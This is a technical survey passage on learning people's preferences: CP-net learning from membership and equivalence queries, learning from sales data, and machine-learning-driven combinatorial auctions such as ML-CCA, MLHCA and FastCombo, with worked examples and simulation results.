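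The auctioneer doesn't always have to pick the right language in advance. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* reports that if a program can learn each of two classes of valuation from polynomially many value queries, it can also learn a valuation from either class without knowing which class it belongs to. But the valuation may be long in every available language. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) represents valuations by coefficients that capture how items overlap or depend on one another. With *m* items and *k* non-zero coefficients, its algorithm needs at most *mk* − *k* log₂ *k* + *k* value queries, except in rare cases where coefficients cancel out. For 20 items and 32 coefficients, that is 512 queries. In simulated spectrum auctions, the valuations of local and regional bidders had short descriptions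 of this kind, but those of the other bidders did not.

Even in a small auction, a person may have to answer many questions. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, ran the XOR learner in nine auctions, each with six items and three simulated bidders. The learner needed about ten interactions with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency. The simulated bidders answered value and demand queries from a stored XOR bid, so their answers were probably more consistent than a person's would be.

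## Learning a CP-net from queries and from past choices

The buyer in the supply-contract example may know which of two contracts is better without being able to draw a CP-net. A program can work out the net from such comparisons, but it has to recover both the graph and the tables. If the graph is already known, one question per row is enough to fill the tables. Finding the graph is harder because each issue might depend on any of the others.

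### How a reversed answer reveals a parent

In the buyer's net, payment depends on delivery, and the warranty depends on payment. A program that doesn't know this can ask about swaps. It first asks whether the buyer would rather pay later or upfront, given fast delivery and a warranty, and the buyer chooses later. Given slow delivery and no warranty, the buyer chooses upfront, so payment must depend on delivery, the warranty or both. The program then asks about slow delivery with a warranty, and the buyer again chooses upfront. This case differs from the first only in delivery, so delivery is a parent of payment.

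With more issues, the program can use a binary search. The options on all the other issues form the context of a swap. If the buyer's preference differs between two contexts, the program asks about a mixture that takes half of the differing options from each. The buyer's answer must differ from the one given in one of the two original contexts, and a parent lies among the issues that separate the mixture from that context. Each question halves the candidates, so ten questions are enough to find a parent among 1,000 issues.

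### Why corrections alone are not enough

An agent might try to avoid asking questions by predicting what its user prefers and revising its net whenever the user's choice proves it wrong. In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) treat this as learning from equivalence queries, where the agent's current net is the hypothesis and the unexpected choice is the counterexample. They prove that no such method can learn all acyclic nets efficiently, even if all tables are complete and every counterexample is a swap.

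Their proof uses an issue on which the user prefers "yes" only if all of its parents are "yes". With 1,024 issues and ten unknown parents, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible sets of parents. Suppose that in the agent's net, the user always prefers "no" on this issue. The user can reply that they prefer "yes" when every other issue is "yes". This is true for every possible set of parents, so it rules none out.

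If the net contains a row in which the user prefers "yes", the user can choose a context that fits the row but has few other "yes" options, and reply that they don't prefer "yes" there. This reply rules out only the sets that lie entirely within those few issues, which is fewer than one set in 10^18 when there are 20 "yes" options. Real users would not deliberately choose the least helpful corrections, so an agent may do better in practice, but this is not guaranteed.

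### Combining corrections with questions

Adding membership queries removes the obstacle. Koriche and Zanuttini's learner for acyclic nets works like this:

1. Start with an empty net. Wait for a swap that the current net gets wrong.
2. If the user has a preference that the net lacks, add a row for it and store the swap as the row's supporting example.
3. If an existing row gives the wrong answer, its issue has an undiscovered parent. Find it with a binary search between the context of the new swap and that of the row's supporting example.
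4. Add the parent. Use the supporting examples to decide which of the parent's options each row applies to, and return to step 1.

Koriche and Zanuttini imagine a robot that picks evening outfits for its owner, Susan. Each outfit has a coat, hat, jacket, pants, shirt and shoes, with two options for each. Susan prefers a red shirt if her jacket and pants are the same colour and a white one otherwise. One evening, the robot lays out a black jacket, black pants and a white shirt. Susan changes the shirt to red, and the robot records that red is better. On another evening only the white pants are clean, and she changes a red shirt to white.

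The robot's rule about shirts must be missing a parent. The next morning it asks Susan whether she prefers a red shirt with the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and the pants and shoes from the second. She doesn't. It then asks the same question with the first evening's pants, and she does. Only the pants changed, so the robot has identified them as a parent with two questions. It will discover that the jacket is also a parent when it makes another mistake.

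Every correction adds a row or a parent that belongs in the true net, so the learner never has to undo one. For a true net with *r* rows and *e* arrows over *n* issues, the learner needs at most *r* + *e* + 1 equivalence queries and at most *e*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ membership queries, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the net but only with the logarithm of the number of issues. All the membership queries are about swaps, which people can judge more easily than pairs of outcomes that differ in many ways.

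The result assumes two options per issue and no cycles. It allows incomplete tables, in which the user has no preference in some contexts, and lets an issue have any number of parents. But it doesn't help with long tables that a short rule could replace. Koriche and Zanuttini showed that learning such rules efficiently is at least as hard as learning general DNF formulas, a problem that had long been open.

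They also designed a learner for tree-shaped CP-nets, where each issue has at most one parent. It can learn from any pair of outcomes, not just swaps. In their example, the robot lists three flights and Susan books the second, which differs from the first in ticket class and departure time. The robot asks 14 questions and learns that her preferred class depends on the departure time, and that her preferred departure time depends on the day of travel.

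### Questions without corrections

In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) consider equivalence queries unrealistic for people, partly because a shop normally tries to guess the best product for a customer rather than predict how the customer would compare any two products. Susan's robot learns from her corrections, so it never asks her to check its net. If she doesn't correct it one evening, it chose the right outfit, but its net may still be wrong.

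Alanazi and colleagues therefore use only membership queries. For a tree with complete tables and two options per issue, their learner asks about each issue in two contexts that differ on every other issue. If the two answers agree, the issue has no parent; otherwise, a binary search finds the parent. For the supply contract, this takes eight questions, two for each issue and one more for each of the two issues that have a parent. That is only four fewer than asking about all 12 swaps.

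The reduction in questions is much larger for a chain of 20 issues. The program asks two questions per issue, which makes 40. It also runs 19 binary searches, each over 19 candidates and taking at most five questions, which adds at most 95. The total is at most 135 questions, while there are 10,485,760 swaps to ask about. A program given the graph would need 39 questions to fill the tables, so finding the graph takes at most 96 more.

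If the CP-tables may be incomplete, the learner also has to ask each question in reverse, because answering "no" to "is this better?" doesn't necessarily mean that the other outcome is better. For this case, the table compares upper limits for the same chain. The last column adds 980 issues on which the user has no preference.

| Learner | Equivalence queries | Membership queries with 20 issues | Membership queries with 1,000 issues |
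|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections and questions, any acyclic net | 59 | 95 | 190 |
| Corrections and questions, trees only | 21 | 175 | 270 |
| Questions only, trees only | none | 270 | 4,380 |

The learner without corrections does badly in the last column because it has to check every irrelevant issue. Alanazi and colleagues point out that no learner limited to membership queries can avoid these checks. With corrections, irrelevant issues rarely matter because they never cause a mistake.

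### How close the learners come to the minimum

Two measures from learning theory show how many queries any method must use in the worst case. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of swaps for which every combination of answers is possible. The diner who chooses a dish and a wine has four swaps, two between dishes and two between wines. For any three of these swaps, every combination of answers fits some acyclic net, but some combinations for all four would need a cycle, so the VC dimension is 3.

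For *n* two-option issues, Alanazi and colleagues found that the VC dimension is exactly 2^*n* − 1 if issues can have any number of parents, and at least (*n* − *k*)2^*k* + 2^*k* − 1 if they can have at most *k*. A learner that uses both membership and equivalence queries needs at least about 0.415 times the VC dimension in queries, which is at least 17 for trees with 20 issues. Koriche and Zanuttini had used an earlier bound to argue that their learner was close to optimal, but Alanazi and colleagues showed that this bound fails when issues can have many parents. With the corrected figure, the learner needs at most *e* log₂ *n* plus 0.585 times the VC dimension more queries than the minimum.

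The teaching dimension is the number of examples that a helpful teacher who knows the net needs, in the worst case, to distinguish it from every other net of the same kind. A learner that asks only membership queries can't need fewer, because the teacher could use its questions and answers as examples. For trees with complete tables, the teaching dimension is 2*n*, or 40 for 20 issues. The learner needs the extra 95 questions to find the parents.

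If issues can have any number of parents, the teaching dimension equals the total number of swaps. A buyer might have the same preference in every context but one, so the program has to check every context. With only ten issues, that takes 5,120 questions.

A limit on the number of parents makes the task easier, but two opposite contexts per issue are no longer enough. Susan prefers a red shirt both with a black jacket and black pants and with a white jacket and white pants, so comparing these two outfits would not reveal that the shirt depends on either. Alanazi and colleagues instead use a universal set, a list of contexts in which any *k* issues take every combination of options. For three other issues and at most two parents, four of the eight contexts are enough:

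| Jacket | Pants | Hat | Susan's preferred shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | large | red |
| white | black | small | white |
| black | white | small | white |
| white | white | large | red |

The answers differ, so the shirt has a parent, and a binary search finds one. Suppose it is the jacket. The program then separates the answers for black jackets from those for white ones. The answers about the shirt still differ within each group, so the program searches for another parent. It stops when the answers within every group agree or it has found *k* parents.

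For a fixed *k*, the number of questions grows roughly as *n* log *n*, which is close to the minimum but can still be far too many for a person to answer. For example, one known construction for 800 issues with up to three parents each uses 800 contexts per issue, which requires 640,000 questions before the binary searches begin.

### Missing and wrong answers

These learners rely on every answer being correct. Alanazi and colleagues consider a person who never answers certain questions, or always answers them wrongly, so repeating a question doesn't help. If an issue may depend on all the others, a single missing answer can make exact learning impossible, because that answer may be the only evidence for one row of the issue's preference table.

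When each issue has few parents, the program can ask about the same swap in neighbouring contexts, each of which changes one other issue, and take the majority answer. Only a change to a parent can reverse the preference, so the answer should be the same in most of these contexts. In a tree with 20 issues, every swap has 19 neighbouring contexts. The method works if, for every swap, at most 16 of the 19 questions go unanswered or at most seven get wrong answers. Checking every answer this way would raise the limit for the 20-issue chain from 135 questions to 2,565.

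Other researchers accept an approximate net. *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries* (Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, 2013) describes a program that begins with general questions, such as whether a guitar buyer usually prefers red or gold. It then asks the buyer to compare random pairs of guitars, which may differ in several ways. For each issue, the program tries sets of zero parents, then one, then two, up to a fixed limit. It accepts a set once it has enough relevant answers and some table fits all of them. If no set works, it keeps the general answer, so it always produces a net.

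Guerin and colleagues tested the program on simulated users with random acyclic nets, two options per issue and at most five parents. The table shows results for nets with about as many arrows as issues, when the program required ten relevant answers per issue:

| Issues | Learned net agrees with the user | Disagrees | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 8 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 2% | 33% |
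| 12 | 65% | 2% | 34% |

The learned nets rarely ranked two outcomes wrongly, but they often could not rank them at all. Asking more questions did not always help. With 12 issues, requiring 20 answers instead of 10 reduced agreement to 42%, mainly because the net could rank fewer pairs. Guerin and colleagues suspect overfitting, and found that 8 to 14 answers per issue often worked best. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, so results with real people would probably be worse.

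Real people are less consistent. *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search* (Allen, Siler and Goldsmith, 2017) cites a study in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi and rated the same ten shortly afterwards. In 68% of cases, the ratings implied a different order from the ranking. Allen and colleagues therefore look for the tree that best fits a list of past comparisons, even if no tree fits them all. A tree's score is the average over these comparisons, counting +1 for each one it implies and −1 for each one it contradicts.

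There are about 10^31 possible trees for 20 two-option issues with complete tables, so the program can't score them all. It writes each tree as a short code, with *n* − 1 numbers for the graph and one binary digit per issue for the tables. Changing one element of the code gives a neighbouring tree. The program usually moves to the neighbour with the best score, but 30% of the time it moves to a random one. If it stops making progress, it starts again from a new random tree.

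In tests with 10 to 20 issues, the program learned from 100 comparisons with 4%, 8% or 16% noise. On average, the learned trees implied at least 75% as many of those comparisons as the trees that had generated the data, and they usually contradicted fewer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Allen and colleagues scored the trees on the same noisy comparisons the program had learned from. A learned tree can score better than the true one on such data by fitting the errors.

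*Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* (Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes, according to Alanazi and colleagues, that a group of users shares one net and that noise comes from individual users sometimes deviating from it. Its algorithm processes swaps one at a time and provably learns a close approximation to the shared net. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* presents a related algorithm that also handles disagreements between users.

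More recent work on preferences over combinations often represents them numerically instead of with CP-nets. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) reports that methods for such problems rely on weighted sums, because optimisation software often can't handle non-linear functions. These methods learn the weights by asking users to compare pairs of solutions.

### Learning from what people chose

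Shops rarely record which products their customers rejected. Siler (2017), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices*, therefore studies people who choose from all possible combinations, or a large share of them. Gimenez and Mengin (2024), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, learn CP-nets from sales histories, which list only the products people bought. They assume people are more likely to buy products they rank higher, although advertising or shortages may lead them to buy something else.

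Their method uses the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. To describe a product, it lists the fewest options from which the forward sweep can fill in the rest. In the supply-contract net, the best contract needs no options listed. The contract with slow delivery, upfront payment and no warranty needs only "slow", because the sweep supplies the other two. These descriptions contain exactly the options that go against the net's preferences, so a good net gives popular products short descriptions. Gimenez and Mengin introduced this encoding in *Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization*.

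Suppose ten buyers have signed contracts:

| Contract | Buyers | Options listed, net without arrows | Options listed, supply-contract net |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, later, warranty | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| slow, upfront, no warranty | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| slow, upfront, warranty | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for all buyers | 10 | 11 | 5 |

The net without arrows ranks the most common option first on each issue. Adding the arrows reduces the total from 11 options to five, which is worthwhile if it saves more than the arrows add to the net's description.

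But sales may not show which way an arrow points. If delivery depends on payment instead of the other way round, the total is still five. The two nets differ on whether a buyer who has to pay upfront prefers fast or slow delivery. Gimenez and Mengin mention an earlier proposal to settle such cases by asking users to compare pairs of products.

For acyclic nets with at most *k* parents per issue and *d* options per issue, the number of sales needed for a given accuracy grows with *d*^(2*k*) but only logarithmically with the number of issues. But finding the net that gives the shortest descriptions on average is NP-complete. Gimenez and Mengin prove this using the problem of finding the fewest arrows to remove from a graph so that no cycles remain. Their program therefore looks for a good net rather than the best one. It starts with no arrows and repeatedly adds, removes or reverses whichever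 arrow improves the score most. It ranks the options in each table by how often they appear in the data.

They tested the program on three lists of cars sold by Renault, using 80% of each list for learning. For each remaining car, the program had to predict the buyer's choices one at a time, in random order, given the choices already made. The table shows how often it was right:

| Issues | Cars | One net | Three nets for groups of similar cars |
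|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 27,088 | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| 44 | 14,786 | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| 87 | 17,715 | 91.1% | 92.8% |

The data contained no information about individual buyers, so the nets describe what customers tend to buy, not necessarily what any one person prefers. CP-nets predicted choices better than lexicographic preference trees. Bayesian networks, which model the probabilities of different combinations, were more accurate on the two lists with fewer issues. But they took up to about 100 times as long to make a recommendation, while CP-nets needed at most three milliseconds. The Bayesian networks also didn't finish the test on the 87-issue list within 72 hours, possibly because of the software library used.

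## Statistical models that choose the next question in an auction

The exact learners need a valuation that is short in some language and answers that are exactly right. A more recent family of auctions needs neither. The auctioneer fits a statistical model to each bidder's answers and uses its predictions, which may be wrong, to choose the next question. Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2021), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, describe the basic loop:

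1. Ask each bidder for the values of a few bundles.
2. Fit a separate model to each bidder's answers, so that it predicts a value for every bundle.
3. Find the allocation with the highest predicted total.
4. Ask each bidder what their bundle in that allocation is worth, and return to step 2 until the questions run out.

Suppose the auctioneer asks both bidders in the running example about A, AB and ABC. The first, who values AB at 10, C at 6 and all three at 12, answers 0, 10 and 12. The second, who will pay 7 for any bundle that contains A, answers 7 each time. Linear regression, the simplest model, gives each item a fixed value. For A, B and C, these values are 0, 10 and 2 for the first bidder and 7, 0 and 0 for the second. The predicted total is highest, at 19, when BC goes to the first bidder and A to the second.

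The auctioneer therefore asks the first bidder about BC. The answer is 6, half the predicted 12, but it still raises the value of the best allocation of bundles with known values from 12 to 13, the highest possible total. The final allocation depends only on values that bidders have reported, so a bad prediction can waste a question but can't inflate the total.

But the auctioneer doesn't know that 13 is the maximum. With a fixed limit on questions, no such method can guarantee a good allocation for every valuation, because of Nisan and Segal's exponential lower bound, so researchers judge these auctions by their average efficiency in simulations.

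### The clock auction and the simulated test bed

The usual benchmark is the combinatorial clock auction, which ten countries used to sell radio spectrum between 2012 and 2014, raising about $20 billion. In its clock phase, the auctioneer announces a price for each item and every bidder names their favourite bundle at those prices. If bidders ask for more of an item than is available, its price rises by a fixed percentage, often 5%. The phase ends when no item's demand exceeds its supply. In a supplementary round, bidders can then bid on other bundles, typically up to 500.

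A bidder who asks for a bundle at a price of 7 must value it at 7 or more, so the auctioneer treats the request as a bid of 7. These lower bounds can lead the auctioneer to choose an inefficient allocation. Suppose all three items in the running example start at 1. The first bidder asks for ABC and the second for A, so only the price of A rises. When it passes 5, the first bidder switches to C and the clock phase ends, with the final requests forming the best allocation. But the first bidder's last request for ABC counts as a bid of 6.76, while the final requests for C and A add up to 6. If there are no further bids, the auctioneer gives everything to the first bidder, for an efficiency of 92%. If both bidders raise their clock bids to their true values, the best allocation wins with a total of 13.

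Large clock auctions are slow. According to *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Canada's 2014 spectrum auction of 98 items took 108 rounds over 22 business days. Several bidders used all 500 of their supplementary bids.

Most of the research tests auctions on artificial bidders generated by the Spectrum Auction Test Suite, usually in four of its settings. In GSVM and LSVM, licences gain value in combination, and in LSVM the gain depends on which licences are close together. SRVM has only three distinct kinds of licence. MRVM, the largest and most realistic setting, imitates the Canadian auction with 98 items and ten bidders. With 500 queries per bidder in MRVM, Brero and colleagues reached an average efficiency of 96.4%, compared with 94.2% for the clock auction. In LSVM, the clock auction did slightly better.

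### Better models and a different question

Brero and colleagues used a form of regression that can represent interactions between pairs of items but not larger groups. It can't fit the first bidder's valuation, 10*ab* + 6*c* − 4*abc*, because the last term involves three items. More flexible versions predicted values slightly better, but finding the best allocation with them took so long that the auction's results were worse.

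Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks*, designed a network that can represent any interaction and also respects free disposal. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, with no negative weights, and adds a constant that is zero or negative. It then limits the result *z* to the range from 0 to a cap *t*:

φ(*z*) = min(*t*, max(0, *z*)).

Since no weight is negative, an extra item can never lower the predicted value. The cap makes it possible to represent substitutes. With a cap of 1, the first bidder's valuation becomes

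*x* = φ(*a* + *b* − 1), *y* = φ(*c*), *v* = 6*x* + 2*y* + 4φ(*x* + *y*).

Here *x* is 1 only if the bidder has both A and B. AB is worth 6 + 4 = 10 and C is worth 2 + 4 = 6. All three together are worth 6 + 2 + 4 = 12, because the cap stops the last term from counting twice. The numbers 6, 2 and 4 are also the prices in Boutilier and Hoos's logical bid for this bidder.

Weissteiner and colleagues proved that these networks can exactly represent every valuation with free disposal. Two layers of *q* units each can always fit *q* answers. Finding the best predicted allocation means solving an integer program with two yes-or-no variables per unit, which solvers can handle for networks of moderate size.

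Even a better model can still underestimate a bundle's value, and the auctioneer may then never ask about that bundle and so never find the error. *Bayesian Optimization-Based Combinatorial Assignment* (Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with an auction called BOCA. It replaces each predicted value with an estimate of how high the value could plausibly be, so the auctioneer sometimes asks about bundles it knows little about. Hudson and Sandholm's program also kept an upper bound for every bundle, but used only bounds that free disposal guaranteed.

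Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, changed the type of question because they consider value queries too demanding for most real auctions. Their auction, ML-CCA, keeps the clock auction's demand queries but uses a model to choose the prices.

A demand answer doesn't include a value to fit, so the program trains the model on the bidder's choices. For each past set of prices, it works out which bundle the bidder would choose if the model were correct. If the bidder chose another bundle, the error is the model's estimate of the difference in utility between the two. Training reduces these errors until the model reproduces as many of the bidder's choices as possible. The model may still overestimate or underestimate all values by the same amount, because choices show little about absolute values.

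To find good prices *p*, the program minimises

*W*(*p*) = the sum of all item prices + each bidder's highest utility at those prices.

*W* is never less than the highest possible total value. It equals that total only at clearing prices, where every bidder can have a favourite bundle and any unsold items are free. In the running example, the highest possible total is 13. At the final clock prices of about 5, 1 and 1, *W* is 7 + 5 + 2 = 14, which is too high by the price of B, an item nobody wants. At prices of 6.50, 0 and 1, *W* is 7.50 + 5 + 0.50 = 13, so these prices clear the market.

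The auctioneer doesn't know the true utilities and has to use the models' predictions. The program raises an item's price if predicted demand exceeds supply and lowers it if predicted demand falls short, so prices can fall from one round to the next.

After 100 rounds, and without supplementary bids, ML-CCA averaged 98.2% efficiency in GSVM, compared with 90.4% for the clock auction. In LSVM, the figures were 91.6% and 82.6%. In MRVM, the advantage was much smaller, at 93.0% against 92.4%, and neither auction ever found clearing prices.

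### Where each type of question fails

In *Prices, Bids, Values*, Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2025) proved that in some auctions no set of demand queries, however large, leads to an efficiency much above 50%. Their example has ten identical licences. One bidder will pay 100 for a single licence and nothing for any additional ones. The other values *x* licences at 9*x* + *x*²/25. The best allocation gives one licence to the first bidder and nine to the second, for a total value of 100 + 84.24 = 184.24.

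The second bidder will never ask for nine licences, because their average value per licence rises from 9.04 for one to 9.40 for ten. They want all ten at prices up to 9.40 per licence and none above that. An auctioneer who allocates only bundles that bidders have requested can therefore achieve a total value of at most 100, or 54% of the maximum. Asking for the exact values of the requested bundles doesn't help. Similar examples with more licences bring the figure arbitrarily close to 50%.

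This is consistent with Blumrosen and Nisan's proof that demand queries can replace value queries, because their method sets a separate price for each item, while here all ten licences have the same price. If the auctioneer could charge 9.30 for each of nine licences and 100 for the tenth, the second bidder would ask for exactly nine. Clock auctions normally set one price for identical licences, so the earlier theorem applies to them.

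Value queries avoid this limitation but work poorly at the start of an auction. Before the auctioneer knows anything about the bidders, the models can't identify useful bundles, so most auctions based on value queries begin with random ones. If a bidder wants only the complete set of 98 items, the answers to a hundred random value queries will almost certainly all be 0, while a demand query at low prices reveals the bundle immediately. Random bundles are also hard for people to value. Soumalias and colleagues compare the task to asking someone who wants to bake a cake what they would pay for 30 frying pans and 500 coconuts.

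Combining the two types carelessly can do harm. Suppose a seller has a northern and a southern licence. The first bidder will pay 400 for the northern licence or 2 for the southern one, and gains nothing more from having both. The second will pay 1.10 for the northern licence only. The auctioneer first sets each price at 1, and both bidders ask for the northern licence. When its price rises to 1.20, only the first bidder still wants it. The auctioneer would now correctly give it to the first bidder, but knows only that this bidder values it at 1.20 or more.

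The auctioneer then asks the first bidder about the southern licence and the second about the northern one. The answers, 2 and 1.10, total 3.10, which is more than 1.20, so the auctioneer switches to an allocation with less than 1% of the possible value. Both answers are true, but the auctioneer has compared exact values with a very low lower bound.

### A hybrid auction with a bridge bid

MLHCA, the auction that Soumalias and colleagues built on these results, uses up to 100 queries per bidder:

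1. The auctioneer starts with demand queries at prices that rise as in a clock auction, but in larger steps.
2. A model trained on the answers then sets the prices, as in ML-CCA. If the market clears, the auction ends with a provably optimal allocation.
3. After 40 demand queries, the auctioneer works out which allocation would win and asks each bidder for the exact value of their bundle in it. This is the bridge bid.
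4. The remaining 59 questions are value queries about the allocation that looks best to models trained on both kinds of answer. The auctioneer never asks a bidder to value the same bundle twice.

In the example with two licences, the auctioneer uses the bridge bid to ask the first bidder about the northern licence. The answer, 400, prevents the mistaken switch. In general, once the auctioneer knows the exact total for the current winning allocation, another allocation can replace it only if its lower bound is higher, which means its true total is higher too. So if bidders answer truthfully, the value queries can't make the result worse than it was after the demand queries. Without the bridge bid, the first value query in MRVM reduced average efficiency by 7.3 percentage points, and it took 20 value queries to recover the loss.

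In the example with ten licences, a model trained on the second bidder's demand answers would typically predict about 9.40 per licence, or 84.60 for nine, compared with a true value of 84.24. This prediction is close enough for the auctioneer to ask about nine licences straight after the bridge bid, which raises the efficiency from 54% to 100%.

Soumalias and colleagues also tested how well the models learn from each type of answer. They trained networks on 60 answers from the most important type of bidder in MRVM and measured the average prediction error on a common scale:

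| Training answers | Error on random bundles | Error on bundles the bidder would choose at random prices |
|---|---|---|
| 40 demand, 20 value | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| 60 value | 0.052 | 0.236 |
| 60 demand | 0.103 | 0.128 |

The last column matters more for an auction, because bundles that bidders would choose are more likely to appear in a good allocation. Random value queries rarely include such bundles. Demand queries identify them, but not their exact values. Asking value queries before demand queries lowered efficiency by up to five percentage points.

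The next table shows the efficiency loss (100% minus efficiency) after 100 queries, averaged over 50 simulated auctions per setting. The ML-CCA and clock columns don't include supplementary bids.

| Setting | MLHCA | BOCA | ML-CCA | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 0.00% | not reported | 1.77% | 9.60% |
| LSVM | 0.04% | 0.39% | 8.36% | 17.44% |
| SRVM | 0.00% | 0.06% | 0.41% | 0.37% |
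| MRVM | 4.81% | 7.77% | 6.94% | 7.53% |

In MRVM, MLHCA needed 54 queries to beat BOCA's final result and 74 to beat ML-CCA's. If bidders in ML-CCA also report their true values for every bundle they requested, ML-CCA's loss falls to 6.68%, but this requires up to 100 more answers.

The clock auction's large losses in GSVM and LSVM depend on leaving out the supplementary round. In earlier simulations by Soumalias and colleagues, its loss fell to zero in GSVM and 0.24% in LSVM when bidders gave true values for every bundle they had requested and for their 100 most profitable bundles at the final prices. The researchers call this very unrealistic, because bidders would have to find and value all those bundles. Even with these bids, the loss in MRVM was 6.8%, so the missing bids don't fully explain the hybrid's advantage in MRVM, the most realistic setting.

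More queries can also make up for a weaker model. Brero and colleagues reached 96.4% efficiency in MRVM with 500 value queries, and this 3.6% loss is smaller than MLHCA's loss with 100 queries.

The simulated bidders answer every question truthfully and without error. Brero and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people answering demand queries considered only a few bundles picked in advance, which reduced efficiency by 4% to 11%. Soumalias and colleagues object that participants in one of these experiments received formulas for their values, which made value queries easy and demand queries hard. A telephone company has no such formula, but may know at once that a licence isn't worth its price. Soumalias and colleagues admit that little research exists on which type of question is easier to answer.

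The researchers also tuned the hybrid's networks separately for each type of bidder in each setting. To do the same, a real auctioneer would need a realistic simulation of the bidders before the auction.

### Learning whole sequences of prices

Each method so far chooses the question that looks best now, without planning what to ask after the answer. The same is true of Bayesian pricing, which tries to find clearing prices in as few rounds as possible. In *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Bayesian Learning* (2018), the auctioneer starts with a probability distribution over each bidder's values and updates it after every answer. The next prices are those with the highest expected score, where the score is

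e^(−λ × gap).

The gap is the difference between *W* and the highest possible total, so it is zero at clearing prices. A larger λ increases the score's penalty for prices that only come close to clearing. In one set of test auctions, this method needed an average of 4.5 rounds. An auction that adjusted prices in response to excess demand needed 21.3, even with the best step size chosen afterwards for each case.

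*Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) presents FastCombo, a neural network that learns a strategy for the whole auction. It is trained on simulated auctions with a one-point penalty for every round, so it can learn to choose a less promising price now if the answer will save rounds later.

A one-item example shows the difference. Two bidders want the item, and a price clears the market if it lies between their values. The auctioneer knows that one of three cases applies:

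| Case | Values | Probability | Clearing prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 and 1 | 25% | 1 to 2 |
| Middle | 4 and 3 | 35% | 3 to 4 |
| High | 6 and 5 | 40% | 5 to 6 |

The Bayesian rule with λ = 1 starts at 5, which clears the market in the most likely case. If it doesn't, neither bidder wants the item, whether their values are low or middle. The auctioneer has to try 3 and, if that fails too, 1. The expected number of rounds is

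0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.85.

FastCombo starts at about 3.50. This clears the market with a probability of only 35%, but otherwise the answer identifies the case. If nobody wants the item, the values are low, and if both bidders want it, they are high. The second price always succeeds, so the expected number of rounds is

0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 2 = 1.65.

All five networks the researchers trained learned this strategy. The researchers proved that it is optimal and that the advantage of planning ahead can grow without limit. In one family of auctions with *K* possible cases, always choosing the price most likely to clear takes an average of (*K* + 2)/3 rounds. Choosing prices that split the remaining cases in half takes at most log₂(*K* + 1) rounds, rounded up. With 1,000 cases, the first method takes 334 rounds on average and the second takes at most ten.

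The one-item result depends on λ. The comparison used λ = 1 because it was the default in the original work. With λ = 0.1, the Bayesian rule starts at 4, which also separates the remaining cases, and it needs 1.65 rounds as well.

FastCombo lost this advantage in larger auctions. The researchers tested it on four types of simulated auction from the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite, each with ten bidders and twelve items. The table shows how often each method found clearing prices within 50 rounds, and the average number of rounds it took in the auctions that all the tested methods cleared.

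| Auction type | FastCombo cleared | Bayesian cleared | FastCombo rounds | Bayesian rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 68.7% | 71.3% | 6.59 | 3.45 |
| Paths | 95.1% | 95.5% | 7.95 | 4.54 |
| Regions | 94.2% | 95.5% | 4.80 | 3.32 |
| Scheduling | 97.6% | 98.4% | 4.64 | 4.86 |

The Bayesian method used fewer rounds in three of the four types. FastCombo's clear advantage was computing time, as it needed only 5 to 35 milliseconds per auction to choose its prices. The Bayesian method took roughly 300 to 900 times as long, but still no more than about half a minute. Spectrum auctions usually have at most two rounds a day, so saving three rounds would matter far more to their bidders than saving half a minute of computation. FastCombo's speed is more useful in markets that run many quick auctions. The measured times exclude training, which took about 3,800 processor-hours for the 40 networks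 in this test.

FastCombo also has an easier task than MLHCA. Every bidder is single-minded, and the auctioneer knows in advance which bundle each one wants, but not how much the bidder values it. The simulator uses these secret values to check whether the prices clear the market, whereas a real auctioneer would need another test. It is still unknown whether the method works for bidders with many acceptable bundles, or for auctions as large as Canada's.

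### Electricity and share portfolios

Researchers have begun to use these methods outside spectrum auctions. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (2025) adapts the clock auction to an exchange for people who both produce and consume electricity. The basic version changes prices by preset steps, based only on the latest answers. A second version fits a value function to all of a participant's earlier answers and uses it to choose the next prices.

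*Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (Hwang, 2026) applies the hybrid approach to large investors who want to trade shares with one another privately. An investor's value for a trade depends on the whole portfolio, because buying one share may add to a risk the investor already has, while selling another at the same time may cancel it. The platform asks each investor 12 demand queries, then a bridge question and five more value queries.

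In simulations with 18 questions, this hybrid achieved 88.0% of the highest possible total value, compared with 47.8% for value queries alone and 49.6% for demand queries alone. In a separate test with few value queries, the bridge question added 5.6 to 7.0 percentage points.

Hwang also examined why demand queries did so badly alone. They uncovered good trades but didn't provide enough information to identify the best ones. With the true values of these trades, the platform could have achieved 96.7% of the maximum. With only the lower bounds that the answers implied, it achieved between 48% and 59%, depending on how it calculated those bounds.

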